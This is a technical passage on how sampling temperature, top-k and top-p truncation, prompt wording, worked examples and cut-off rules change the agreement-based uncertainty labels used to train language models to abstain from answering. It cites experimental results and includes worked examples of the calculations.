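Two other settings limit which tokens the software can draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Both then sample from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. With k = 2 at T = 1, top-k sampling removes Melbourne from the possible answers to the Canberra question, gives the other two answers probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22, and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.53. Lowering the temperature only makes a rare answer rarer, but truncation removes it, so trainers would never see Melbourne, however many samples they drew.

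Lowering the temperature can also make top-p truncation remove more answers. At T = 0.5, Canberra has a probability of 0.907, so top-p at 0.9 leaves it as the only candidate. Every batch is then unanimous on a question that the model gets wrong three times in ten at T = 1. This assumes that the software applies the temperature before truncating. In the opposite order, Sydney could still be sampled. Many models come with default truncation settings, so a trainer who sets only T may be truncating without knowing it.

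A published temperature can therefore mislead. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) sampled five answers at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, but with top-k set to 20 and top-p to 0.7. If temperature is applied before truncation, the model can't answer Melbourne to the Canberra question even at T = 1.5, because Canberra and Sydney together have a probability above 0.7. The entropy at that setting is 0.61, lower than at T = 1 without truncation.

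### Why recipes use two temperatures

Tjandra and colleagues generate the standard response at T = 0.1 and the sampled answers at T = 1.0. The standard response should be the model's most likely answer, while the sampled answers should show the alternatives. If both used T = 1.0, the target for the Canberra question would name the wrong city 30% of the time, and at T = 0.1 the ten samples would almost certainly agree.

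With this arrangement, the label and the target may describe different answers. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Canberra" (probability 0.3), "It's" (0.3, always followed by "Canberra") or "Sydney" (0.4). At T = 1, 60% of the samples mean Canberra. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable single wording, "Sydney", even though more of the samples mean Canberra. The share that means Canberra drops to 53% at T = 0.5 and 39% at T = 0.25, and near zero the model almost always answers "Sydney". A trainer with a lenient cut-off would see a majority for Canberra at T = 1, label the question "answer", and train the model to reply "Sydney".

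Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) avoid the mismatch in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* by taking the final answer from the cluster with the highest confidence, instead of generating a separate low-temperature answer. With their tuned temperature and count-based entropy, this raised the AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.849 to 0.853 on TriviaQA, from 0.758 to 0.769 on NQ, and from 0.707 to 0.780 on SQuAD. Some of that gain may come from lenient marking, since they drew up to four answers from the chosen cluster and counted it as correct if any of them was. For labeling, the trainer can likewise use a member of the largest cluster as the target, without any extra sampling.

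### Too cold and too hot

As T approaches zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so every question scores close to zero and is labeled "answer", whether the model is right or wrong. At T = 0.2, all ten samples on the Canberra question agree 98% of the time. The FAITH recipe samples at 0.2, so most of its disagreement on a question like this must come from changing the prompt.

At high temperatures, answers start to vary for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. Keeling and Street give the example of "The cat sat on the", which a model continues with "mat" or "chair" at low temperature but might continue with "train" or "pear" at high temperature. The vocabulary contains many such implausible tokens, and their combined probability grows quickly with T. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the right token has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1, and the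 other 0.01 is spread evenly over the rest. The right token's probability falls to 0.87 at T = 1.2, 0.32 at T = 1.5 and 0.03 at T = 2. If every token in a ten-token answer were like this, the chance of getting all ten right would be 90% at T = 1 and only 25% at T = 1.2. Real tails aren't flat, so the real effect is milder, but it is still larger for long answers than for short ones. This is also the best argument for truncation, since a mild top-p removes much of the implausible tail while keeping alternatives with non-negligible probability.

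Sampled answers sometimes vary because the question is ambiguous. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) cites a question from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that knows this may still give different numbers in different samples, and a batch sampled at a higher temperature will contain more of them. Labeling the question "abstain" because of this variation would teach the model to over-refuse.

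### What the temperature sweeps found

Four groups have measured how temperature affects the detection of wrong answers. None used the resulting labels to train a model to abstain, so the evidence is about ranking.

Pawar and colleagues ran the widest temperature sweep, at T = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. As T rose, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one meaning cluster generally went down, but the AUROC did not consistently improve. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the one-cluster share fell from 89% to 79%. If any disagreement in meaning led to an "abstain" label, the share of those labels would have risen from 11% to 21% with the same model and questions.

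The best temperature differed between datasets. On AmbigQA the AUROC peaked at 0.700 at T = 0.5 and fell to 0.461, worse than chance, at T = 1.2. On HotpotQA it was 0.634 at T = 0.5 and peaked at 0.706 at T = 1.2. These figures come from a classifier that the researchers trained on semantic entropy and token probabilities, so they don't show how entropy alone would respond. With only about 200 questions per dataset, some of the variation is probably noise.

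Raising the temperature doesn't always stop samples from agreeing on a wrong answer. At the default settings of T = 1.0 and mostly ten samples, between 39% (AmbigQA) and 99% (summaries of invented financial texts) of the model's wrong answers came from questions whose samples formed a single cluster. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the method clusters answers by the similarity of their embeddings and may merge two dates that differ only in the year.

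For one small model, temperature made almost no difference. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA, with ten samples per question in their standard protocol. Before they fine-tuned it, the results were:

| Method | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |

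The three entropy scores are within about 0.01 of one another. In the same paper, the average over three repeated runs at T = 1.0 is 0.815, so the differences between temperatures are about as large as those between runs. SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many samples support the main answer, did improve by 0.03. It is similar to the agreement share, so this is slight evidence for staying near T = 1 when labeling by agreement share.

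As with the sample count, labels can change with temperature even when AUROC stays flat. The entropy of the one-token Canberra question rises from 0.48 at T = 0.6 to 0.80 at T = 1.0, so its label would flip under any fixed cut-off between those values.

### Mixing temperatures

Since the best temperature varies, one option is to sample at several. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, sample five answers per question, one each at temperatures 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. They tested this on four models and four question sets, and judged correctness on a separate answer sampled at T = 0.1.

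A single fixed temperature is risky because the best value in their results varied with the model and dataset. Semantic entropy worked best for Falcon-40B at T = 0.6 on TriviaQA and at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, it worked best at 1.0 on TriviaQA.

They compared three strategies with an "oracle", the fixed temperature that scored highest on the test questions. Averaged over all the uncertainty measures they tried, mixed temperatures fell 3.77% short of the oracle, a fixed temperature that had worked best on other models and datasets fell 5.34% short, and a random fixed temperature fell 5.85% short. For count-based semantic entropy alone, the average shortfalls over the sixteen pairings of model and dataset were 2.3%, 4.5% and 6.0% respectively.

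Most of mixing's advantage over a borrowed temperature comes from Falcon-40B. Without that model, mixed temperatures fall 2.7% short and a borrowed temperature 3.1%, which is nearly the same. The other three models are all instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), and most people who do abstention training start from such a model. For them, mixing seems more a safe choice than a better one. Cecere and colleagues report that mixing is statistically level with the oracle everywhere, but on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct the count-based scores were 0.753 for mixing and 0.814 for the oracle, a gap a trainer would want to know about.

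Samples drawn at mixed temperatures also need their own cut-off. Averaging the Canberra question's probabilities over the five temperatures gives 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.47, which is close to sampling at a fixed T of 0.6. Five answers from the mix all agree 47% of the time, compared with 17% for five answers at T = 1. A trainer who switched to mixed temperatures but kept a cut-off chosen for T = 1 would therefore label many more questions "answer".

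### Fitting one temperature

Lamb and colleagues instead tuned a single temperature, T, on questions with known answers. They ran the model over the reference answers and adjusted T by gradient descent to make the correct tokens as probable as possible. They also tried a version that flattens the distribution wherever the model's top token is wrong. Tuning T this way requires the model's token probabilities but no sampling.

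They then compared the fitted value with two fixed ones from earlier work: T = 1.0, as in Farquhar and colleagues, and T = 0.5, from Kuhn and colleagues. They used three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ten samples per question and four independent runs. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC of count-based semantic entropy at detecting wrong low-temperature answers was:

| Dataset | T = 1.0 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
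|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| NQ | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD (with passages) | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the score by 0.06 to 0.08 on every dataset. Going from 0.5 to the fitted temperature added 0.01 to 0.05. The fitted temperature did not always score higher than 0.5, though. When the researchers weighted the answers by their probabilities instead of counting them, T = 0.5 scored 0.745 on NQ and the fitted temperature scored 0.737.

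A single temperature generally did better than more flexible corrections, including one that learns a separate temperature for each token position. The proposed explanation is that flexible methods mostly fit filler words, which are numerous and carry no meaning, while a single temperature can't adjust to those words specifically.

It is unclear how far the poor result at T = 1 generalizes. Hu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.832 at T = 1.0 from a smaller Qwen model of the same generation, also on TriviaQA. Their prompt, clustering model and method of judging correctness were all different, and any of these could explain the gap.

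### Is T = 1 the non-arbitrary choice?

These results raise a doubt about labeling questions by agreement at all. If a trainer can increase or reduce agreement by changing the temperature, agreement may depend more on the temperature than on the model.

One common way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and take the share of matching answers. Keeling and Street argue that the spread of answers can't be a reliable signal of confidence. They reason that whatever confidence the model has must be encoded in its weights, which stay the same whoever samples from it, while the spread also depends on the temperature the user picks. Truncation makes the problem worse, because a top-p close to zero would make almost any model look consistent.

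One argument for sampling at T = 1 is that developers normally train a model at that temperature, adjusting its weights until its probabilities match the text it has to predict. Sampling at T = 1 with top-p at 1, which means no truncation, draws from exactly those probabilities, while other settings distort them. Keeling and Street accept that this deals with the distortion, but add that nobody has given a positive reason to think the spread of answers tracks the model's confidence even at these settings.

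This argument applies to a model trained only to predict text. Abstention training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, whose later training often rewards responses that people prefer. This moves the model's probabilities away from the frequencies in any text. Hu and colleagues note that training on human preferences worsens calibration and concentrates probability on the favoured answer. Sampling at T = 1 still uses the model's unaltered distribution, but there is less reason to think that this distribution estimates anything.

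T = 1 wasn't consistently the best setting for detection in the sweeps either. It was the worst of the three settings for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on all three datasets, and about as good as 0.6 or 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The results for the two Falcon models were the opposite of what the argument from training would lead us to expect. Falcon-40B, the only model in that test without instruction tuning, did best well below T = 1, while Falcon-7B-Instruct did best at T = 1 on TriviaQA. Two models are too few to draw conclusions from, but these results don't suggest that pre-trained models have a natural temperature that instruction tuning disrupts.

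The sweeps measure correctness, so they don't refute Keeling and Street, who are asking about confidence. If a model is overconfident, samples at T = 1 could reflect its confidence faithfully and still predict its errors badly. A trainer making abstention labels needs a signal that predicts errors, which is a good reason to tune T. T = 1 without truncation remains a sensible default, mostly because it is easy to state and reproduce.

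### Choosing a temperature on questions with known answers

A trainer with a modest answer key can test a few temperatures directly. No published recipe covers the whole job, but the studies above suggest how to go about it:

1. Draw several hundred questions from the same source as the training questions, and find or write their answers. Two hundred is too few. With that many, Pawar and colleagues got a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.82 around an AUROC of 0.746, which is wider than most of the temperature effects. Put half of the questions aside.
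2. Generate one standard response per question at T = 0.1 and mark it right or wrong. Keep these marks for every temperature, so that only the uncertainty scores change.
3. Sample answers at T = 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, using the N, the prompt and the entailment model planned for the real labeling run. Turn truncation off explicitly. If the model's token probabilities are available, fit a temperature to the reference answers as well and add it to the list.
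4. Read some of the disagreements at each temperature. If they are mostly garbled sentences, or different readings of an ambiguous question, that temperature is too high for the purpose.
5. Compare the temperatures at the same share of "abstain" labels, for example by marking the 30% of questions with the highest entropy at each one. This removes the overall shift in entropy, which a new cut-off would absorb anyway. Then count how many of the marked questions have a wrong standard response. If more than 70% of the questions score exactly zero, the temperature is too low to fill the quota without picking among ties.
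6. Resample the questions with replacement a thousand times or so, and see how often the leading temperature stays ahead. If it often loses its lead, use T = 1.0.
7. Check the chosen temperature on the questions set aside. The best of five settings will look better than it is on the questions that selected it, which is also why the oracle in the mixed-temperature study is a hard target to match.

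With 300 questions in the working half, four temperatures and ten samples per question at each temperature, this test takes 12,000 short answers plus the clustering. The trainer has to repeat it for a new model or a very different kind of question, because the best temperature changed with both. Someone without an answer key can't run the test and has to choose between T = 1.0 and a mixture of temperatures based on results from other people's models.

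## How the prompt changes which questions look uncertain

Changing the temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities a model gives its answers, but changing the prompt can reorder them. This is because the model computes those probabilities from all the text it receives, including the instruction, any worked examples and the exact wording of the question. A trainer who wants to know how sure the model is about Australia's capital can only measure how sure it is when given a particular prompt.

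### Short answers or full sentences

Tjandra and colleagues used a short-answer prompt and a full-sentence prompt, but only the short-answer prompt includes worked examples, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of answer length.

The comparison is still valuable, because they trained models on the labels from each prompt. Their score, the accuracy-engagement distance, is 0 for a model that answers everything correctly and 1 for a model that answers everything wrongly. These are the averages on new questions from the training datasets:

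| Source of the labels | Short answers | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 0.467 | 0.380 |
| Entropy over exact strings | 0.438 | 0.521 |
| Semantic entropy, DeBERTa | 0.427 | 0.411 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3-70B | 0.428 | 0.364 |

With short answers, all three kinds of label helped about equally. With full sentences, whose varied wording inflates string entropy, labels from counting strings did worse than no training. DeBERTa's labels also did slightly worse than no training, so only the larger entailment model was worth using there.

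Longer answers also contain more details that the entailment model can treat as differences in meaning. Tjandra and colleagues gave their Llama judge an example in which "He met a pie-man" does not entail an answer that adds a horse, a cow and a fox. By that standard, "Canberra" and "Canberra, founded in 1913" could land in different clusters. But *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeBERTa misses matches between short TriviaQA answers, which inflates the entropy.

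Detection of wrong answers seems less sensitive to length. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that also take images, semantic entropy's AUROC went from 0.71 to 0.72 when the answers got longer. Removing the options from multiple-choice questions cut accuracy from 65% to 36%, while the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.80. The labels would have changed much more than the AUROC did. A model that can rule out two of four options looks surer than one that has to produce the answer, and with four options the entropy can't exceed 1.39 nats. A trainer who labels multiple-choice questions for a model that will face open ones would probably label too many questions "answer".

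### Worked examples, and which ones

Worked examples show the model what an answer should look like. Without them, a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may ramble, and the rambling counts as disagreement. Examples also set the length of the answers. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), short example answers made instruction-tuned models write much shorter stories, which lowered the total uncertainty of the output.

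Most researchers pick one prompt and don't vary it. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, November 2026) still uses a single instruction, five examples and ten samples at T = 1.0 by default.

The best evidence that the choice of examples matters comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They wanted to know whether training a model on facts it doesn't know makes it invent more answers, so they first had to find out what it knew. Their method, SliCK, runs as follows for each question:

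1. Draw ten random sets of four worked examples, all of the same type as the question. A question about a capital gets examples about capitals.
2. With each set, generate one greedy answer (T = 0, always the most probable token) and 16 sampled answers at T = 0.5.
3. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer by exact match.
4. Sort the question into one of four categories.

They applied this to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using questions built from a database of facts. The shares below come from their counts for 81,700 training questions.

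| Category | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right with all ten example sets | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right with some sets | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, some sampled answer right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 34% |

The MaybeKnown questions show the effect of the prompt alone. Greedy decoding is not random, so only the choice of examples could change an answer from right to wrong, and it did for a quarter of the questions. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model answered Punta Gorda (correct) with some sets of examples and Belmopan with others. A trainer who used one set and a low temperature might have seen ten answers of Punta Gorda or ten of Belmopan, depending on the set.

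The greedy answer depended on the examples for 45% of questions about what music an artist plays, but for only 17% of questions about where someone was educated. Part of the music figure may come from answers such as "rock" and "alternative rock", which exact match treats as different. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed exact match, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases or answers at another level of detail.

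SliCK scores answers against an answer key, not against each other, so a question that the model answers the same wrong way every time counts as Unknown. The study is therefore direct evidence that examples change answers, but only indirect evidence that they change agreement labels.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, and its later answers were consistent with the categories. It got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, whichever category they had trained it on. When they used fewer than ten example sets to label the questions, the model later answered more of the "Unknown" ones correctly, so more of those labels had been wrong. They take this as evidence that varying the prompt is crucial, but using fewer sets also reduces the number of answers, from 170 with ten sets to 85 with five. A question is Unknown only if every attempt fails, so using fewer attempts would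 mislabel more questions even if the examples had no effect. Testing one example set with 160 samples would have separated the two explanations, but they don't report that test.

In one experiment, half the training questions were labeled Unknown, and replacing their reference answers with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions, so it got about 36% of all of them right, compared with 43% before. Some of the questions it refused were ones it could have answered correctly.

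MaybeKnown questions made the best training material. A model trained only on those questions, with their reference answers, scored 43.6% on the full test set, while one trained only on HighlyKnown questions scored 40.5%. This is a problem for agreement labeling, because a trainer who pooled answers from ten example sets would see disagreement on many MaybeKnown questions and mark them "abstain".

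The exercise took more than 15 million model calls, which is one reason they tested only one model. In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used 20 runs per question, each with three randomly drawn examples. They kept only questions that the model got right in every run or in none. Twenty runs are enough to find the clear cases, though a question that the model gets right 5% of the time would still be missed in all 20 runs 36% of the time. Even with this smaller number of runs, they reproduced the main result on Qwen and Llama models, finding that learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on facts the model had known by about 15 percentage points. They did not train for abstention.

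### Offering "I don't know" as an answer

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried three prompts that invite the model to admit ignorance. They tested them on two sizes of Llama-2-Chat before any abstention training. The table shows how often each model, when given these prompts, admitted doubt or occasionally answered correctly on questions it had previously got wrong. PopQA is another set of factual questions.

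| Prompt | TriviaQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 13B | PopQA, 7B | PopQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you know the answer?" | 7.5% | 14.2% | 31.8% | 81.8% |
| "Are you sure?", after an answer | 57.9% | 0.3% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| Worked examples that include "Unknow" | 25.8% | 1.5% | 85.3% | 25.1% |

Asking "Are you sure?" exposed most of the smaller model's errors but almost none of the larger model's. No wording worked reliably on both, so a trainer can't assume that a prompt that reveals one model's uncertainty will reveal another's.

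Inviting "I don't know" in the prompt also affects agreement labels, because refusals form a meaning cluster of their own. Suppose the ten answers to the Canberra question split 7, 2 and 1, with an entropy of 0.80. If the prompt now allows "I don't know" and the three wrong answers all become refusals, the split is 7 and 3 and the entropy falls to 0.61. At a cut-off of 0.75, replacing wrong answers with refusals changes the label from "abstain" to "answer". If all ten answers are refusals, the entropy is zero and the label is "answer", with a standard response that is most likely "I don't know". The simplest remedy is to leave the option out while sampling. A trainer who has to keep it can count every refusal as a separate meaning, or label the question "abstain" whenever refusals pass a set share.

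### Rewording the question

Even with a fixed instruction and no examples, the question itself can take many forms. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested what happens when a fixed number of answers is spread over several paraphrases. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ, and ran every setting five times. These are the AUROCs of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 at T = 1:

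| Wordings × answers per wording | TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.756 | 0.602 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.795 | 0.615 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.803 | 0.620 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.801 | 0.611 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.831 | 0.624 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.820 | 0.633 |

Six answers to six wordings did as well as twelve answers to one wording. The gain on NQ is only about two points, and repeated runs varied by up to about one point.

The benefit also depended on the model. With twelve answers and a different uncertainty measure, going from one wording to six raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for Llama-2-Chat, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. Cox and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences makes a model more sensitive to wording, so the larger gain is the relevant one for most abstention training.

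They found no loss of accuracy from paraphrasing, but in *Just rephrase it!* (2024), paraphrasing generally lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B while raising its AUROC from about 0.6 to about 0.7. For the 13B model, it lowered the AUROC too, from 0.72 or 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.71. An automatic paraphrase can be harder to understand than the original question or slightly change its meaning, and the disagreement this causes doesn't reflect what the model knows.

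Wording can matter more than temperature. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, asked a model 500 moral questions, each five times in the same words and once in each of five paraphrases. As they raised the temperature, answers to the repeated question became less consistent, but consistency across paraphrases hardly changed. So at a low temperature, samples from one wording can agree even when the answer depends heavily on the phrasing. The effect may be weaker for factual questions, since moral questions often have no agreed answer.

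The prompt's effect may also be weaker for newer models. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini nearly always gave the same answer to rephrased yes/no questions, while Llama-3.1's answers were closer to an even split. However, those questions were logic puzzles, not factual questions.

### Why ten prompts beat more samples from one

Suppose a trainer wants the share of answers that say "Canberra", averaged over all reasonable prompts. Each prompt has its own true share, and these shares vary around the average with variance σ²_between. Sampling m answers from one prompt estimates that prompt's share with an error variance of σ²_within/m, where σ²_within is the variance of a single answer around its prompt's share. Averaging over P independently chosen prompts divides both parts by P:

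variance = σ²_between/P + σ²_within/(P·m)

Increasing m, the number of answers the trainer draws, shrinks only the second term. With one prompt, the estimate's typical distance from the average therefore can't fall below the typical distance between prompts.

Suppose the average share is 0.7 and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.2, with some prompts giving 0.5 and others 0.9. The total variance of a single yes-or-no answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance between prompts is 0.2² = 0.04, and the remaining 0.17 is within prompts.

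| Prompts × answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 10 × 1 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 1 × 160 | 160 | 0.20 |
| 10 × 16 | 160 | 0.07 |
| 160 × 1 | 160 | 0.04 |

Ten answers from ten different prompts give a more precise estimate than 160 answers from one prompt. For a fixed total number of answers, random variation between answers to the same prompt contributes the same error however the answers are divided among prompts, so one answer per prompt is always the most precise choice. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this design at T = 0.4, with a different worked example for every answer. The FAITH recipe does the same at T = 0.2. Several answers per prompt make sense when each new prompt takes a lot of work to write, or when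 the trainer wants to measure how much the prompts differ.

The advantage of using several prompts depends on the assumed value of 0.2. At 0.05, the standard error would be 0.06 for one prompt sampled 160 times and 0.04 for ten prompts sampled 16 times each. The measured split between prompt and sampling variance depends on the quantity studied. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to prompts and 11% to repeated sampling, but for fluency (how many ideas a response contains) the figures are 4% and 34%. *SPUQ* (2024) found that improvements in calibration levelled off at about five altered prompts.

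Pooling prompts also raises the entropy. If one wording always produces "Canberra" and another always produces "Sydney", each has an entropy of zero, but an even mixture has 0.69. The entropy of pooled answers is at least the average of the separate entropies, and the excess measures how much the answer depends on the prompt. Pooling can therefore catch some errors that the model repeats every time under a single prompt. A cut-off chosen for one prompt will also label more questions "abstain" when the trainer switches to ten.

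### Labeling with the deployment prompt

A developer who will always use one prompt can fairly object that the formula counts differences between prompts as error. If the model answers "Canberra" 90% of the time under that prompt and 70% on average across prompts, the 90% is the relevant number, and 160 samples under that prompt would estimate it to within about 0.02. Averaging over prompts that no user will trigger would teach the model to refuse too often. Tjandra and colleagues follow this logic by using the same prompt for labeling and training.

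The objection holds for the parts of the prompt that stay fixed in deployment, usually the instruction and the answer format. It doesn't cover the question, which users will phrase in their own ways while the training set contains only one phrasing. Developers also rewrite their instructions, and a model that learned to refuse under one instruction can stop refusing without it.

SliCK provides some evidence that averaged labels carry over to a new prompt. Gekhman and colleagues labeled questions using four worked examples but trained the model with only an instruction and no examples. At its best point in training, the model still answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly and almost none of the Unknown ones. But those are the two extreme categories, and the prompt matters most for questions between them. None of these studies trained one model on single-prompt labels and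 another on many-prompt labels to compare their refusals.

For now, a reasonable design is to keep the parts of the prompt that will stay the same in deployment and vary the rest. For a question-answering product with a settled instruction, that means keeping the instruction, writing ten paraphrases of each question and sampling one answer to each at T = 1.0. Generating these answers takes no more compute than drawing ten samples from one wording, but the paraphrases take extra model calls and some checking. Bonagiri and colleagues kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on an automatic quality measure, and reading a few dozen by hand would show whether such a filter lets through paraphrases that change the meaning. A developer who doesn't know what prompts the model will meet should also vary the instruction and the worked examples.

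## Setting the cut-off and testing whether labels repeat

Pooling answers from several prompts raises most entropy scores, and lowering the temperature usually reduces them. The number of labels this changes depends on the kind of cut-off. Published recipes use a fixed entropy value, a fixed fraction of the questions, or a majority rule on the size of a meaning cluster.

### Three kinds of cut-off

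A higher temperature or a larger N tends to raise scores across the whole dataset, so with a fixed cut-off, as in the recipe of Tjandra and colleagues, more questions get labeled "abstain".

With a fixed fraction, the trainer ranks the questions by entropy and marks the top share, which is half in R-Tuning-U. If a new temperature added 0.2 nats to every score, or doubled every score, the ranking and the labels would stay the same. Labels change only when questions swap places across the boundary, and some will because a new setting doesn't change every score equally. For instance, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves the Canberra question from above an evenly split question to below it.

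Marking a fixed fraction of questions "abstain" also hides changes that should alter the labels. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) tested Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that gives away the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. A 50% rule would mark half the questions "abstain" in both cases.

Splitting ties arbitrarily also makes the labels less repeatable. Suppose 70% of the questions have unanimous answers and the rule labels half the dataset "abstain". The other 30% all get that label, and the program has to pick two in seven of the unanimous questions to reach half. If it picks at random, two runs on the same scores will give different labels to about 29% of the dataset. Breaking ties by file order makes the labels repeatable, but they then depend on that order.

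*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses a cut-off of half the samples in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. The model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". It earns the reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers share that answer's meaning, and for "unsure" if fewer do. The equivalent labeling rule would label a question "answer" whenever the largest cluster holds at least half the samples. A 5–5 split meets this cut-off, so the model can earn the reward for being sure of either of two contradictory answers. Requiring six of ten would prevent that.

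A majority rule carries over from ten samples to twenty because the cut-off is always half, although small batches tend to overstate the largest share. Rounding can change the cut-off slightly. An and Xu round up, which would require three of five samples, or 60%. The majority rule can also be less sensitive to temperature than a fixed entropy cut-off. The Canberra question's top answer still has a share of 0.59 at T = 1.5, so with enough samples the majority rule labels the question "answer" at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.5. With a fixed entropy cut-off of 0.75, the label changes between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0.

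Majority rules and entropy cut-offs can disagree on the same batch. Splits of 6–2–1–1 and 4–3–3 have exactly the same entropy, 1.09, but only the first has a majority answer. The five-of-ten rule accepts both a 5–5 split, with entropy 0.69, and a batch with five matching answers and five that all differ, with entropy 1.50.

### Why an entropy value doesn't carry over between sample counts

The largest possible plug-in score is ln N, which is 1.61 at N = 5, 2.30 at N = 10 and 3.00 at N = 20. The highest cut-off that Tjandra and colleagues tried, 2.25, would therefore mark no questions at N = 5.

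The meaning of lower cut-offs also changes. The table shows how many answers can differ from the largest cluster, and from each other, before a question is labeled "abstain".

| Cut-off (nats) | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.00 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.50 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2.25 | no limit | 8 | 12 |

Small batches are stricter than large ones at a cut-off of 0.25 but laxer at 1.00, because at 1.00 40% of five answers can differ from the most common one, compared with only 25% of twenty. A trainer who halves N to save money therefore can't assume the error will go in a particular direction.

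Ten answers can also produce only 39 different scores, because they can split in 42 ways and three pairs of splits tie. Five answers can split in only seven ways. No batch of ten can score between 0.33 and 0.50, so every cut-off in that range produces the same labels. The 8–2 split scores 0.5004, just above this gap. With τ = 0.50, one of the nine values in the sweep by Tjandra and colleagues, an 8–2 question is labeled "abstain", but it would be labeled "answer" if the program rounded scores to two decimals first. Placing τ in the middle of a gap, for example at 0.40 or 0.55, is safer.

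Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln N, can make the problem worse. An 80–20 split has an entropy of 0.50 at any sample count, but the divided value falls from 0.31 at N = 5 to 0.22 at N = 10 and 0.17 at N = 20.

*KBM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the entropy by a different maximum. Its certainty score is 1 − H/log₂(k), where H is the entropy in bits and k is the number of distinct answers in the batch. The paper trains a model to decide when a question needs a web search, and labels the training questions from thirty answers each at T = 1. Questions scoring below 0.9 count as unknown. One dissenting answer in thirty gives a score of 0.79, the highest possible with any disagreement, so a question counts as known only if all thirty answers match. The resulting model sent 86.5% of test questions to the search engine, compared with 67.5% for a version trained on answer-key labels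 with the same cut-off.

Dividing by log₂(k) also produces odd rankings. Twenty-eight matching answers and two that share a different answer score 0.65. If those two also differ from each other, the score rises to 0.73, even though the model has given three distinct answers instead of two.

### Cut-offs calculated from the scores

A trainer can also set the cut-off from the scores, without an answer key. *Semantic Entropy Probes* describes a "best split", which chooses the τ that minimizes the total squared distance between each score and the average score on its side of the cut-off. If every score rises by 0.2 or doubles, the cut-off moves with them and the labels don't change. This is also true of a fixed fraction, but the best split doesn't set in advance what share of questions gets each label. However, it always divides the questions into two groups, even when the model knows nearly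 all the answers.

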